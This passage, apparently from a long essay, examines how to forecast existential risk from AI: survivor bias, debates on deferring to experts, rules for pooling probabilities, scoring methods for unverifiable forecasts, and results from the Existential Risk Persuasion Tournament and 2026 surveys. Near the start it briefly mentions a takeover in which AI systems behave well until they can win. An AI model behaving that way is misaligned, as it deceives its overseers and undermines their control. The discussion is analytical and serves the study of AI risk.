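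People disagree about whether survivors should ignore their survival altogether. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he couldn't have observed his own death. Someone who accepts this reasoning can treat humanity's survival as some evidence that the risk has been low.

Survivor bias is also weaker for disasters that leave people alive to record them. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether a model's predictions for smaller and more common disasters fit the record. One of Robins's readers similarly inferred from the distribution of annual deaths in wars and epidemics that extinction is orders of magnitude less likely than the loss of 10% of humanity in a year, and asked why AI should be different when it would kill people largely through conflict and disease. The comparison is useful for those causes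 of death, but less useful for an AI takeover in which systems behave well until they can win, because such a takeover might have no smaller versions to count.

The record therefore gives some support to a low fallback but doesn't show whether it should be 0.5% or 5%. A forecaster whose model gives 42% can try both and find that her answer barely changes, but one whose model gives 0.01% needs to spend most of her effort on choosing the fallback.

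### The case for deferring

Even a well-corrected figure is one person's opinion. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that in virtually all cases people should give their own view no more weight than that of any one epistemic peer, meaning someone equally likely to be right about the question.

He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about a particular tree. Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knows only this has no reason to favor either and should say 60%. Over thousands of such trees, averaging their estimates would give the outsider smaller errors than siding with one person. Adam knows as much as the outsider about their reliability, so he should say 60% too. If he then raised his answer because he finds the leaf shapes convincing, he would be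 counting them twice, since they are why he said 80% in the first place.

Averaging more people's guesses reduces the error further. If their errors are independent, the average of 10 guesses has a typical error about a third as large as that of a single guess, and the average of 100 has a tenth. Lewis thinks a forecaster should move more than halfway toward the views of people who are better placed to judge. He compares a layperson to a sundial and an expert to an atomic clock, since the layperson's guess adds almost nothing once the expert's is known.

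The philosophers Adam Elga and David Christensen also defend conciliation. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) contrasts them with "steadfast" philosophers such as Thomas Kelly, who think it can be reasonable to keep an opinion despite disagreement. The paper quotes an example from Christensen in which five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly. One does the sum in his head and becomes highly confident that each owes $43, while another does the same and becomes highly confident that each owes $45. Both have seen the same bill, so neither can attribute the disagreement to something the other missed. Each now knows that at least one of them made a mistake, and has no reason to think it was the other.

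Lewis expected people to claim exceptions for themselves. A forecaster may have found an argument that seems to settle the question. If the experts already know the argument and still disagree, she has probably misjudged its force. If they don't know it, she should estimate what they would think after hearing it, then publish it and find out. She may also believe that the experts are biased, but Lewis would ask how she is better, since the same bias may affect her and knowledgeable experts who are biased can still be more reliable than an unbiased amateur.

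### Yudkowsky's case against deferring

Yudkowsky thinks that modesty throws away evidence, because a good reasoner uses everything she knows, including what she knows about her own reasoning. If she has practiced avoiding common biases and checked her predictions against results, she should ask how accurate people with that history tend to be. The modest person, as he describes her, asks only how accurate people who think well of their own reasoning tend to be, and that group includes many cranks. He applies the same rule to dreams. Most dreamers believe they are awake, so a waking person who could consider only that she believes she is awake would have to give about a one in three chance that she was asleep.

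Yudkowsky also argues that nobody applies modesty consistently. Most people on Earth believe in God, but when he raised this with an advocate of modesty, the advocate replied "just no". An atheist who defers to majorities on other questions has used his own judgment to decide that this majority doesn't count. Yudkowsky sees no principle that would let people use their judgment to choose whom to trust but not to answer the question itself.

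In reply, Lewis puts the probability that God exists at 10%. He discounts the majority view because most believers didn't reach it independently, and discounts it further because better-informed people tend to be atheists. He doesn't go much lower because some excellent reasoners believe in God. His modesty gives more weight to people with better judgment, so a forecaster who can show that she is one of them can rely more on her own view. This also answers the dream example, since people have good evidence that they are awake.

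He accepts that choosing the experts can take considerable judgment. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have said that no one could build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while Manhattan Project physicists would have said it was possible. An outsider had to know that the question was about physics to defer to the right group. AI risk poses the same difficulty. Engineers who build AI systems, researchers who study their safety, and forecasters with good records on other subjects may disagree, and deciding who is best placed to know is partly a judgment about AI.

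Lewis admits that only a minority of the philosophers who study disagreement accept views like his, so a consistently modest person should apparently give up modesty. He exempts modesty from its own rule, and concedes that this is inelegant.

Track records could in principle settle how much deference is right. Yudkowsky says he would pay very serious attention to modesty if he saw its advocates outperforming other people. Lewis's impression is that celebrated contrarians are right more often than chance but wrong more often than not, so even they would do better to rely on the consensus while they investigate. Neither offers systematic data, and nobody has a record of forecasting existential catastrophes. Forecasting tournaments, which score people on other questions, are the nearest substitute.

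In practice the two are closer than their slogans suggest. Yudkowsky once disagreed with a colleague, Anna Salamon, about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs. She wanted to improvise a session and see what happened, while he spent about two months on a careful script, which failed. He has since hesitated to disagree with her, especially after she has heard his reasons. He had the more impressive record as a teacher at the time, so anyone who trusted reputations would have picked the wrong person. In *Living in an Inadequate World* he also warns that sloppy readers will find experts inadequate whenever they look, even when the experts are adequate.

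Lewis allows that a person might decide for herself which considerations matter and how they connect, and defer to others only on how much weight each deserves. This is a sensible way to use a staged model, because a forecaster who trusts her own list of stages can ask AI researchers how soon dangerous systems will be possible and security specialists how likely people are to contain one, then multiply their answers.

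The oak tree argument is persuasive when two people are equals and have shared their reasons. In disputes about existential risk, it is hard to decide who the equals are. Yudkowsky is right that this takes judgment, but that doesn't justify ignoring a large number of informed people. A forecaster whose estimate is far from all of theirs should expect to revise it toward theirs. If she revises it only a little, she should be able to name the evidence that makes her more reliable than they are.

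### Three ways to combine probabilities

Suppose the forecaster decides to give other people weight. She then needs a rule for combining their numbers with her independent impression.

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. According to the philosopher Weber, this is the standard reading of the equal weight view, which gives a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. Log-odds pooling takes a weighted average of the log-odds instead. If the imaginary forecaster is at 40% and gives equal weight to a group at 8%, linear pooling moves her to 24% and log-odds pooling to 19%. The gap between the two results widens as the group's probability falls. If the group is at 0.1%, linear pooling gives 20% and log-odds pooling gives 2.5%.

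An average of either kind always falls between the lowest and highest inputs. Easwaran and colleagues argue that this is a mistake when people hold different evidence. Suppose two forecasters both start with a probability of 1%, investigate separately, and each arrive at 10%. Their prior odds were 1 to 99, and each investigation raised them to 1 to 9, a factor of 11. If the evidence is independent, someone who hears both reports should multiply the prior odds by 11 twice, which gives 121 to 99, or 55%. If both forecasters relied on exactly the same evidence, the second report adds nothing, and the answer is 10%.

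In log-odds, with L₀ for the prior and L₁ and L₂ for the two reports, the rule for independent evidence is

L = L₀ + (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₀)

Easwaran and colleagues call their rule Upco, for "updating on the credences of others". According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own when the opinions are about an objective chance.

The prior matters as much as the reports do. In its simplest form, Upco assumes a prior of 50%, so two reports of 10% both count as evidence against the catastrophe and combine to 1.2%. A forecaster who wants to combine evidence about a rare event therefore has to find out what the others believed before they saw their evidence.

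She also has to judge how much their evidence overlaps. Easwaran and colleagues suggest raising each person's odds to the power of a weight. If five partly dependent people provide as much evidence as three independent ones, each gets a weight of three fifths. Raising each forecaster's factor of 11 to the power of three fifths brings the 55% down to 15%. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula handles such correlations well in general.

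| Two reports of 10% | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Independent evidence, prior of 1% | 55% |
| Partly shared evidence (weights of three fifths), prior of 1% | 15% |
| Same evidence, prior of 1% | 10% |
| Independent evidence, prior of 50% | 1.2% |

Even with fully independent evidence, 55% can be too high. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who draw a coin from an urn in which some coins are fair and the rest land heads two times in three. Each person has separate evidence about which kind they drew, and each gives heads a 60% chance. Adding their evidence about heads directly would give 69%, which can't be right, because no coin in the urn is that biased. They should first combine their opinions about which kind of coin it is, which gives 62% for heads.

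Forecasts of existential risk often have the same structure. Suppose both forecasters think that the world is either high-risk, with a 30% chance of catastrophe, or low-risk, with a 0.1% chance, and that their evidence only helps them tell which. If each starts at 1% and separately reaches 10%, their combined answer is 27%. That answer could never exceed 30%, however many other forecasters agreed with them.

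Linear pooling has its own faults, one of which is that the result can depend on the order in which a person meets others. Someone who starts at 10%, averages her estimate with that of a person at 20%, and then averages the result with that of a person at 60% ends at 37.5%. In the reverse order, she ends at 27.5%. She can avoid this by averaging all three estimates at once.

Easwaran and colleagues also object that linear pooling almost never preserves independence. Suppose two people each regard two events as independent, and one gives each event a 20% chance while the other gives each 80%. The average for each event is 50%, so independence would imply a 25% chance of both. But the average of the two people's forecasts for both events happening is 34%, as with the two-stage model whose inputs depended on one unknown. Still, 34% is the right answer for someone who thinks one of the two people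 is right but doesn't know which, because learning that the first event had happened would be a reason to trust the higher forecast of the second.

The choice of rule depends on why people disagree. Linear pooling is right when the weights are the chances that each source has the correct probability. The formula for model error is a linear pool of the model's number and the fallback. Log-odds pooling is better when people have read the same evidence and each has somewhat misjudged its strength, since those are errors in log-odds. Adding evidence is right when each person has found something the others haven't. Most people who publish estimates of AI risk have read one another's arguments, so adding their evidence together would usually count the same evidence several times.

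### Robins's two attempts

Robins made these adjustments in public twice, and the details show how much the choice of rule can matter. In June 2025, working through eleven claims that would each undercut the case for doom, he arrived at 30.63% for AI doom by 2040. He thought this was too high, and multiplied it by three numbers:

- 0.75 for the record of failed doomsday predictions;
- 0.2 because superforecasters, people picked for their accuracy on questions that were mostly settled within a year or so, thought the risk was tiny;
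- 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials didn't seem to be alarmed.

The result was 2.76%. Robins called the three numbers Bayes factors (likelihood ratios), which should multiply odds, but he used them to multiply a probability. A probability of 30.63% corresponds to odds of about 0.44 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.09, the product of his three factors, gives about 0.04 to 1, or a probability of 3.8%.

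The slip lowers the result by only about a percentage point here, but the error is much larger at higher starting figures. As one reader noticed, his method could never give more than 9%, even to someone who was certain of doom before the adjustments. Applying the same factors to odds would reduce 99% only to 90%.

Even with the arithmetic corrected, the factors still need justifying. A factor of 0.2 means that superforecasters would be five times as likely to give such low estimates in a safe world as in a doomed one. Robins gave reasons for trusting superforecasters but none for that ratio. Multiplying all three factors also assumes that they are independent. Superforecasters know that past prophecies failed and can see that AI companies are pressing ahead, so their estimates probably already reflect some of the evidence behind the other two factors.

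Readers disputed the evidence too. One who worked in government would have dropped the third factor, because top officials know much less about emerging risks than Robins supposed. Another disputed his claim that AI companies seemed unworried, quoting Alphabet's CEO, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the underlying risk is "actually pretty high". A reader who checked the study behind the superforecasters' average of 0.12% said that it had deliberately sought out people skeptical of AI risk, so the average was a poor guide to what superforecasters in general believed.

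By 2026 Robins had decided that his use of Bayes factors was "completely wrong". His model now gave 42.22%. (He gave the earlier figures as 37.5% before adjustment and 3.38% after it, which is the same multiplier of 0.09 applied to a higher starting point.) He dropped the discount for failed prophecies. He also dropped the one for insiders, partly because many of them had since warned about AI in public. He kept the superforecasters, whose median in a recent survey was 0.88% by 2050, and gave them 60% of the weight in a linear pool:

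0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Log-odds pooling of the same forecasts with the same weights gives 4.9%. The two answers differ by a factor of three and a half. Robins said that his 60% was largely arbitrary and that he could equally have adjusted logarithmically.

His own reasoning supports the linear rule. He wrote that he should defer to the superforecasters almost completely if they are well calibrated, and much less if they are biased toward neglecting AI risk, as he suspected. He was unsure which source to believe, and if 60% is the chance that the superforecasters have the right number, the linear pool follows. Under linear pooling, their exact number also hardly matters. If they had said 0.0088%, a hundred times lower, his answer would have fallen only to 16.9%. It would have fallen to 0.3% under log-odds pooling, which lets one very confident group overwhelm everyone else.

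Whichever rule Robins used, his two inputs were forecasts of different events. The superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity by 2050, which would include a disaster that kills a billion people and is followed by a full recovery. Robins was estimating the chance of doom, which he was willing to define as either extinction or an outcome that leaves human life significantly and irreversibly worse. His definition excludes that disaster but includes a permanent AI dictatorship that kills hardly anyone, which the superforecasters' event does not cover. The 2025 figure had a similar problem. It covered extinction and any collapse that reduced humanity to fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy for at least a million years, so it left out a takeover in which AI systems kept several million people alive.

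The pooled estimate also depends on the deadline. The superforecasters' median for 2100 was 2.4%. Combining that with Robins's unchanged 42.22% gives a forecast for the century of 18.3% from the linear pool and 8.7% from the log-odds pool.

Splitting the forecast by event can matter more than any of this. Suppose half of Robins's 42.22% consisted of outcomes in which fewer than 10% of people die. The superforecasters' number doesn't directly apply to that half. Pooling their number with only the other half gives about 9%, and adding back the first 21% gives 30%, well above the 17.42% he published. Robins might reasonably expect the superforecasters to doubt a takeover of that kind too, and lower the 30% accordingly, but he would be guessing at a forecast he didn't have.

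## What forecasting tournaments show about whose estimates to trust

Deciding how far to defer to someone would be easier if people had track records on existential risk. The organizers of an ordinary forecasting tournament collect probabilities and later score everyone against what happened. They can't do that for human extinction, so they have to score something else.

### Why an ordinary score fails

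Most tournaments score forecasts by squared error, also known as the Brier score. A forecaster who reports probability r loses (1 − r)² points if the event happens and r² points if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is p, she minimizes her expected loss by reporting p, which makes squared error a proper scoring rule.

If a forecaster's score counts only when humanity survives, she never incurs the penalty that would apply after extinction. Her expected loss is then (1 − p)r², where p is the probability of extinction she believes and r is the one she reports, so she can reduce it to zero by reporting zero, whatever she believes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes the same problem in business. A manager asks how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter but will pay for the answer only after the quarter ends. The respondent should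 say zero, because a bankrupt firm won't pay her anyway.

Some catastrophes would leave somebody to keep the books. If s is the chance that the score still counts after the event, the expected loss is

ps(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

and the forecaster minimizes it by reporting

r = ps/(ps + 1 − p)

This means multiplying her true odds by s. If she puts the risk at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and sees a one in ten chance that her score will still count, she should report odds of 1 to 40, or 2.4%. If she thinks that chance is one half, she should report 11%. Every other proper scoring rule gives the same result. An organizer who knew s could divide the reported odds by it to recover her true odds, but forecasters are likely to disagree about the aftermath as well as the risk.

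Scoring distorts forecasts when the chance of being paid depends on the outcome. Lehmann notes that an organizer can safely score a random tenth of the questions, because this shrinks both penalties by the same factor and the best report is still p, the probability the forecaster believes. The price a person will pay for a bet on the end of the world is distorted in the same way as the score.

Even if humanity survives to score a forecast in 2100, a score that arrives so late gives forecasters little reason to work harder today. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) makes the same criticism of tournaments in general, arguing that feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

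### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying people to predict one another's forecasts. An organizer recruits forecasters with good records and splits them into two teams that work separately. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast, and earns more the closer her prediction is. The organizer can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in.

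The hope is that people who expect others to aim for the truth will aim for it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without talking to each other, but other answers can be Schelling points too. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Agreement on any of those numbers is stable, because whoever changes alone loses the prize. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modeling, and expect their own modeling to give the same number, only 500 million is stable.

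Serious modeling of existential risk probably doesn't lead everyone to the same number. Carlsmith and Soares have both thought hard about AI takeover, and they disagree about what happens by default.

The method can also hide what people believe. Suppose every forecaster privately puts the risk at 10% but expects the others to say 1%. Each scores best by saying 1%, so the organizer sees agreement on a number that nobody believes. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have no reason to expect bias from one another. But those records come from questions that settled within about two years, so they don't establish that the same people are unbiased about extinction.

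Rewarding people for matching others' answers can also discourage them from using rare knowledge. Lehmann uses a game that pays two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should still say "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Sharing helps with a fact in an obscure article, but the whole team can read an unpopular argument without changing its median forecast. A forecaster's own model therefore doesn't improve her score unless it helps her predict what other people will say.

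The direct evidence for reciprocal scoring is encouraging but narrow. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, oil prices and temperatures. One group competed on squared error, another competed on closeness to a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group knew its prizes were random. Median scores on the main measure, where lower is better, were −0.53 for squared error, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than squared error.

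All of those questions settled within four weeks. Lehmann also points out that the organizers scored the superforecasters against real outcomes, and that participants may have treated the panel as a stand-in for the truth. In a tournament on extinction, organizers can't score the panel against outcomes either. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for unverifiable questions and thought the evidence was too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet, mainly because respondents rarely understand how their answers determine their rewards.

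### Near-term questions and self-resolving markets

An organizer can score people on questions that resolve soon and give more weight to the long-run forecasts of those who do well. This rewards knowledge of the next few years. If skill at short-run questions doesn't carry over to forecasting extinction, the method gives extra weight to people who may all be making the same mistake about it.

Near-term questions also help show whose estimates to trust only when forecasters disagree about them. If worried and unworried forecasters both give an outcome 40%, its likelihood ratio is 1, and seeing it happen is no reason to favor either group. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. Few near-term questions could therefore show which group to trust.

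Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that never has to learn the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing; at 5%, it lasts for 20 forecasts on average. The last forecast, q, then stands in for the truth. Someone who moved the forecast from r₀ to r receives

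q ln(r/r₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − r)/(1 − r₀))

except that the last few people get a flat fee. A forecaster who raises the market from 10% to 20% earns 0.044 if it closes at 20%, and loses 0.037 if it falls back and closes at 10%.

The last forecaster's estimate is a sensible reference for scoring the others because she has seen all their reports. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium when forecasters are rational, are indifferent to financial risk, start from the same prior, and have evidence that is independent given the true outcome. If the shared prior is ten times too low, the last forecaster starts from it too, and the others lose money by moving away from it unless their evidence persuades those who come later. If the forecasters have all read the same flawed paper but treat one another's reports as independent, each new forecaster counts the flaw again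 and pushes the market further from the truth.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried reciprocal scoring on extinction questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (A summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute swaps the two counts, but its own tables list 88 superforecasters.) Over four stages, participants made forecasts alone, then refined them and their written reasons in teams. For dates after 2030, they also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored higher when those predictions were more accurate, and the organizers gave prizes for good written arguments.

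"Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. "Extinction" included any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Event | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
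| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |

Which risk ranks higher can depend on whether forecasters are estimating the chance of catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, about twice the chance they gave AI. But they gave nuclear weapons only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction by then, a fifth of the chance they gave AI.

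The experts' estimate of AI extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. One would expect the gap to shrink like this if the two groups disagreed partly about when powerful AI will arrive. A later survey of the participants partly supports this explanation. Asked to assume that AI able to replace human labor exists by 2070, superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Most of the gap remained even when both groups made the same assumption about timing.

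Experts and superforecasters disagreed about more than AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that the two groups were closest on nuclear war, but it measures the gap in percentage points. One reader noted that the experts' median for nuclear extinction was 0.55%, which is over seven times the superforecasters' figure, a ratio nearly as large as the one for AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. General attitudes to danger, or to small probabilities, may explain part of the apparent dispute about AI.

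The medians also don't show how much individuals differed. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers on human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%. If the answers were averaged (a linear pool), the highest 5% alone would bring the average above 1.5%, four times the superforecasters' median.

### Why so few people changed their minds

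The organizers had hoped that argument and prize money would bring the two groups' estimates closer together. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the groups should have been able to converge on good predictions but didn't. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. If they had treated one another as equals and followed Lewis's advice, their estimates would have moved much closer.

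Participants who later discussed the failure to converge gave mundane reasons for it. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complex questions and had wanted live calls. In addition, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The failure to converge therefore doesn't show that the disagreement would persist after better discussion.

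Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' answers, seemed to support the lower estimates. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this. The expert figure comes from five people. Superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may know well from years of discussing forecasts. People who assume that others think as they do will also score well if they hold the most common view, even if that view is wrong.

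### Percentages or odds

The institute also surveyed members of the public, whose answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% in one format, but one in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when the question asked for odds.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement saw this as evidence of anchoring, the tendency to lean toward whatever numbers are in view. Percentages suggest a range from 1 to 99, while people mostly encounter long odds in lotteries. The reader asked whether anchoring also explained the experts' estimates for AI. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought tournament participants were less vulnerable, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader agreed, but pointed out that an effect a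 thousand times smaller would still matter.

It isn't clear that the odds format itself caused the lower estimates. Another reader expected a list of very unlikely examples to lower answers more than the format would, and proposed separating the two effects by pairing percentages with mostly very rare examples and odds with fairly common ones. Until someone runs a test like that on experts, it is reasonable to discount estimates from people who had never thought about the question. A forecaster can check her own estimate by writing it both as a percentage and as one in some number, and asking whether she would have given either figure unprompted.

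### What happened to the near-term forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, so the organizers could score the forecasts against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes AI progress as the main surprise. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

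| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The four results aren't independent, since one burst of progress in language models could produce all four. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress, but the strength of the evidence may be closer to a single ratio of three or four.

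The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also further off on the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would be removing from the air. They expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

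Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but the typical participant did no better than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Such rules do well on slow trends and on rare events that don't happen, and many of the questions were of these kinds. The no-change rule also gives extinction a probability of zero, so it would score perfectly on that question until extinction happened.

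Participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate quarter were about as worried as the rest. This undercuts the argument that superforecasters deserve more trust about extinction because they forecast better, since they didn't forecast better on these questions. It also gives no general reason to trust the experts more.

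Superforecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress still have a reason to raise any estimate that depended on it, and their conditional answers suggest by how much. Their estimate rose to 1% when they assumed powerful AI by 2070. Someone who thinks they were wrong only about timing should therefore raise the estimate to about 1%, not to the experts' 6%.

### The search for cruxes

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the dispute. The concerned group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, the figure that Robins first used for his discount. The definition of existential catastrophe excluded a takeover with several million survivors and a large economy, so the estimates would not reflect any disagreement about such outcomes.

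Participants looked for cruxes, which are questions that will be settled by 2030 and whose answers would be expected to change their beliefs most. A forecaster's current probability is the average of what she would believe after each answer, weighted by how likely she thinks that answer is. Someone who puts the risk at 20% might think that a certain warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing by 2030 and would raise her estimate to 56%. If it doesn't appear, her estimate should fall to 16%. A skeptic at 0.12% who gives the sign a 1% chance can't go above 12% if it appears, and her estimate can barely fall if it doesn't. The two groups will therefore converge very slowly in years without warning signs, and only an event that the skeptics think unlikely could bring them together quickly.

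The 2022 tournament contains one possible event of this kind. Its participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the evidence will favor the experts' view by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters' view by only 99 to 91. Even his affirmation would mostly be evidence about when such AI arrives, and would leave open whether it is dangerous.

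### Estimates from 2026

The institute now regularly surveys AI experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, participants estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For such a catastrophe from any cause, the medians were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

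These answers depended heavily on how fast AI develops. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median for 2100 was 2% if AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Superforecasters gave a higher probability than the experts, 70% against 62%, to a much smaller event, an AI accident or attack that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. They evidently do expect serious harm from AI, but disagree with the experts about how bad it could get.

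In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which takes the median forecast of four leading models. On September 10 the median risk of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

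The case for taking AI models' risk estimates seriously rests on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasting test, on which an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had already claimed that a system built on a language model matched them there, though the system trailed the market consensus on a harder set of questions from prediction markets. The questions on these tests settle quickly, so good results, like a superforecaster's record, are limited evidence of skill at forecasting existential risk. The models also aren't an independent check on human opinion. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers, so it can find the published estimates of experts and superforecasters. A forecaster who has already allowed for those people's views should be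 wary of counting AIRO's estimates as separate evidence.

Attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, gave much higher estimates in a survey that February. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment that would not necessarily make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

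Surveys that define catastrophe broadly can produce numbers that sound like estimates of existential risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to the University of Queensland (2026), such an outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

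| Respondents | Event | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 5% |
| AIRO models | AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 2100 | 12.3% |
| Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| MIT's 272 experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or global democratic collapse, for each of 18 AI risks | Five years | 10% or more |

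The last row describes events perhaps a thousand times less deadly than those in the first two. The summit's 25% isn't directly comparable to the panel's 5% either, because a peaceful but permanent loss of control would count toward only one of them.

Questions that ask respondents to predict how others will judge an outcome need particular care, because predicting that 30% of experts will say something has happened is different from giving it a 30% probability of happening. After launching LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report because of an error involving such a question, according to a reader's note under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

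### Who answers the survey

Differences between respondents may matter as much as differences in wording. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. In 2026, LEAP's experts put the risk of nearly the same event at 5%, even though AI had advanced faster than the tournament's forecasters expected. Some people may have become less worried, but the two groups were recruited separately. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading danger.

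A median can be very sensitive to who responds. Suppose 40% of a field puts the risk at 10% and the other 60% puts it at 0.5%. If everyone answers, the median is 0.5%. If the more worried group is three times as likely to answer, it makes up two thirds of the respondents, and the median rises to 10% without anyone changing their estimate.

One reader of the tournament results suspected that the sample of experts was skewed by personality as well as by membership of a movement. Spending months debating existential risk with strangers is normal for superforecasters but unusual for working scientists, so the experts who signed up may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The reader proposed giving all participants a personality test and recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a comparison group. Based on the published results, this explanation is a guess, though the experts' high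 dropout rate is consistent with it.

One critic made a sharper version of the complaint about the summit survey, arguing that the organizers had invited people partly for their views, recommended memos by some of the most central figures, polled the attendees and then presented the results as what leaders in the field think. An organizer accepted that the group was selected but thought that many had answered before reading the memos. Whether or not they had, the critic is right that the results represent a selected group. The median estimate was 25%, but the respondents had chosen careers in reducing existential risk, and they were at the summit partly because their estimates were high.

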